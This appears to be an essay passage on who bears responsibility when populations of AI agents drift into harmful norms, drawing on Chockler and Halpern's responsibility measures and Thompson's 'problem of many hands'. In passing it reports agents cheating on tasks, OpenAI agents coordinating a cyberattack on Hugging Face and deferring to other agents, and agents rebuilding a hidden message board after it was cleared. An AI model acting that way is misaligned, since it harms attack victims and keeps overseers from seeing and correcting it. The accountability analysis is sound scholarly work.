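If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before another's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree is 1/501. These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the 11–0 one, whereas Shapley values divide up a fixed total.

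Suppose a population of 24 agents abandons its convention whenever at least six of them are committed to another letter, and chance plays no part.

| Committed agents planted | Others to remove before one becomes decisive | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 12 | 6 | 1/7 |

Planting twelve agents instead of six lowers each agent's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/7, although the takeover is just as complete. But if one person planted all twelve, that person's decision has a degree of 1, because the old convention would have survived without it.

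In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that the result always depends on which variables the model includes, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because it makes people argue about which model represents the world better.

Even when nobody plans a norm, the agents' behavior still has shared causes. In the naming games by Downes and colleagues, the agents settled on M in every run under one wording of the instructions and in 7 of 20 under another. Those figures suggest that switching to the second wording would have prevented this in about 65% of runs, and in those runs the choice of wording has a degree of responsibility of 1. A single encounter between two agents might be decisive only if dozens of other encounters had also gone differently, which would give it a degree of a few percent.

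The measure therefore assigns each agent little responsibility if the model contains only agents and their encounters, but not if it also includes what the agents share. Chockler and Halpern interpret low degrees of responsibility as a sign of fault tolerance, meaning that a system keeps working when parts of it fail. If ten planted agents each have a degree of 1/5, an operator must remove five of them to stop the takeover. If every agent has a low degree of responsibility for an unwanted norm, removing a few agents will not help, and the operator should look for a shared cause.

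Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects is blameless given what the doctor knew, but may be highly blameworthy given what the doctor should have known. A company whose agents drift into a harmful norm is in a similar position. It may not have expected the norm, but published experiments now show that groups of agents can hold positions their members would rarely choose outside the group, so ignorance is a weaker excuse.

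Neither figure is a moral judgement. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He would ask whether each person's conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

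An official can challenge this approach by saying, often truthfully, that someone else would have done the same thing. When a norm has no single origin, nearly everyone can make this excuse, because in a large population another agent would usually have filled the same role. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present.

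Ignorance does not excuse negligence. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they didn't foresee, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By the same reasoning, an operator can be responsible for a drifted norm without having predicted which norm would emerge, as long as the operator should have known that norms of that kind were likely.

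Even when every individual has answered for their part, the harm may be much greater than their combined faults. Thompson proposes holding people responsible for the design of the organisation. Those who knew of a flaw and had the authority to fix it should answer for leaving it in place. The organisation should also name overseers to monitor and correct its structure. They need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because much of the relevant knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

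According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), existing systems of accountability assume that every important outcome has at least one identifiable party who was sufficiently involved in causing it and knew enough about it. The paper proves, within a formal model of people and AI agents acting together, that this assumption must fail once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold. How much this matters for a real population depends on how well the model describes it.

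### Who should answer for a drifted norm

The people who set the interaction rules decide which agents meet, what they remember and what earns a reward. These choices can determine the norm even if the agents stay the same. Passaro and colleagues changed the winning word from "she" to "he" by changing only the network. In the DeepMind run, the shared library spread the false proofs. Thompson's idea of responsibility for design applies most directly to the people who set such rules, but it is less convincing when the rules had another purpose. For example, the German wiki's feed of recent edits shaped the agents' conventions, but its operator had not set it up for that purpose.

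The case for holding the model's developer responsible is that all copies of the model share one response rule, so a single flaw in training can affect every agent, and only the developer can correct it at its source. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on tasks where agents running on other models did. Training can also affect how agents treat one another. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to others.

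*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents the opposing argument that developers cannot be responsible for behaviour they can neither predict nor fully control. This defence works better for a single agent's unusual act than for a tendency of whole populations. Simulations based on stored response probabilities matched live naming games, so developers can test for at least some of these tendencies in advance. But developers may not know how many copies a customer will run, or under what rules.

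Those who deploy the population do know this. They choose the model, the task and the number of agents, and they benefit from the work. The number of agents alone can make a chance outcome nearly certain. Since the behaviour of one agent does not reliably predict that of a team, a deployer that tests agents only one at a time has not tested the system it is using. But a deployer controls only its own agents, and these may pick up a norm from someone else's, which weakens the case for holding the deployer responsible.

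Finally, blame may fall on those who failed to monitor the population. They do not need to know where a norm came from to stop it, and failing to act on a visible pattern is easier to prove than causing one. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI deliberately switched off monitoring systems for the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company also cleared the agents' hidden message board without detecting it, and the agents later rebuilt it.

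Monitoring each agent separately would not be enough, because a norm may be visible only across many of them. Whoever monitors them also needs to know what the operators intended, since an unusual pattern may be harmless. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that no single participant can obtain the ecosystem-wide information needed to oversee interacting agents.

These roles often overlap. OpenAI trained the agents that wrote on the German wiki, ran them and was best placed to monitor them, so one company held most of the roles there. When different companies are involved but the population is closed, the deployer seems the best party to answer for the norm first. It can choose another model, change the rules or refuse to run the system under them, and it can watch what happens. If it was misled about the model, it can hold the developer to account.

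Two mathematical results support giving someone the power to decide. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers processes in which several participants choose in a series of steps. It proves that someone is always responsible for the outcome, roughly in the sense that they could have prevented it, if and only if the process is an "elected dictatorship". This means that every possible course of events includes a point at which one participant, not necessarily the same one each time, can settle the outcome alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that such an arrangement is also necessary to avoid diffusing responsibility among several participants.

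A naming game between 24 ordinary agents has no point at which a person reviews the population's norms with the authority to overrule them. An operator could create one by appointing a reviewer with that authority. The theorems cover processes with a definite end, so a population that runs indefinitely would need regular reviews. The reviewer must also be able to change the agents' behaviour, which a formal appointment does not guarantee.

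Responsibility is much harder to assign on platforms where many people's agents mix. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an agent that causes harm by using strategies it absorbed from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. The harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, a victim may have nobody to claim against, and that no single operator can stop the effects from spreading.

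The law also leaves gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and that outside companies supplying the tools agents use often fall into none of its main categories. A platform could still appoint someone to watch for norms across all its agents and restrict how they interact, but that person could not retrain the agents' models and might not know whose agents they were. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that today's agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication that accountability requires.
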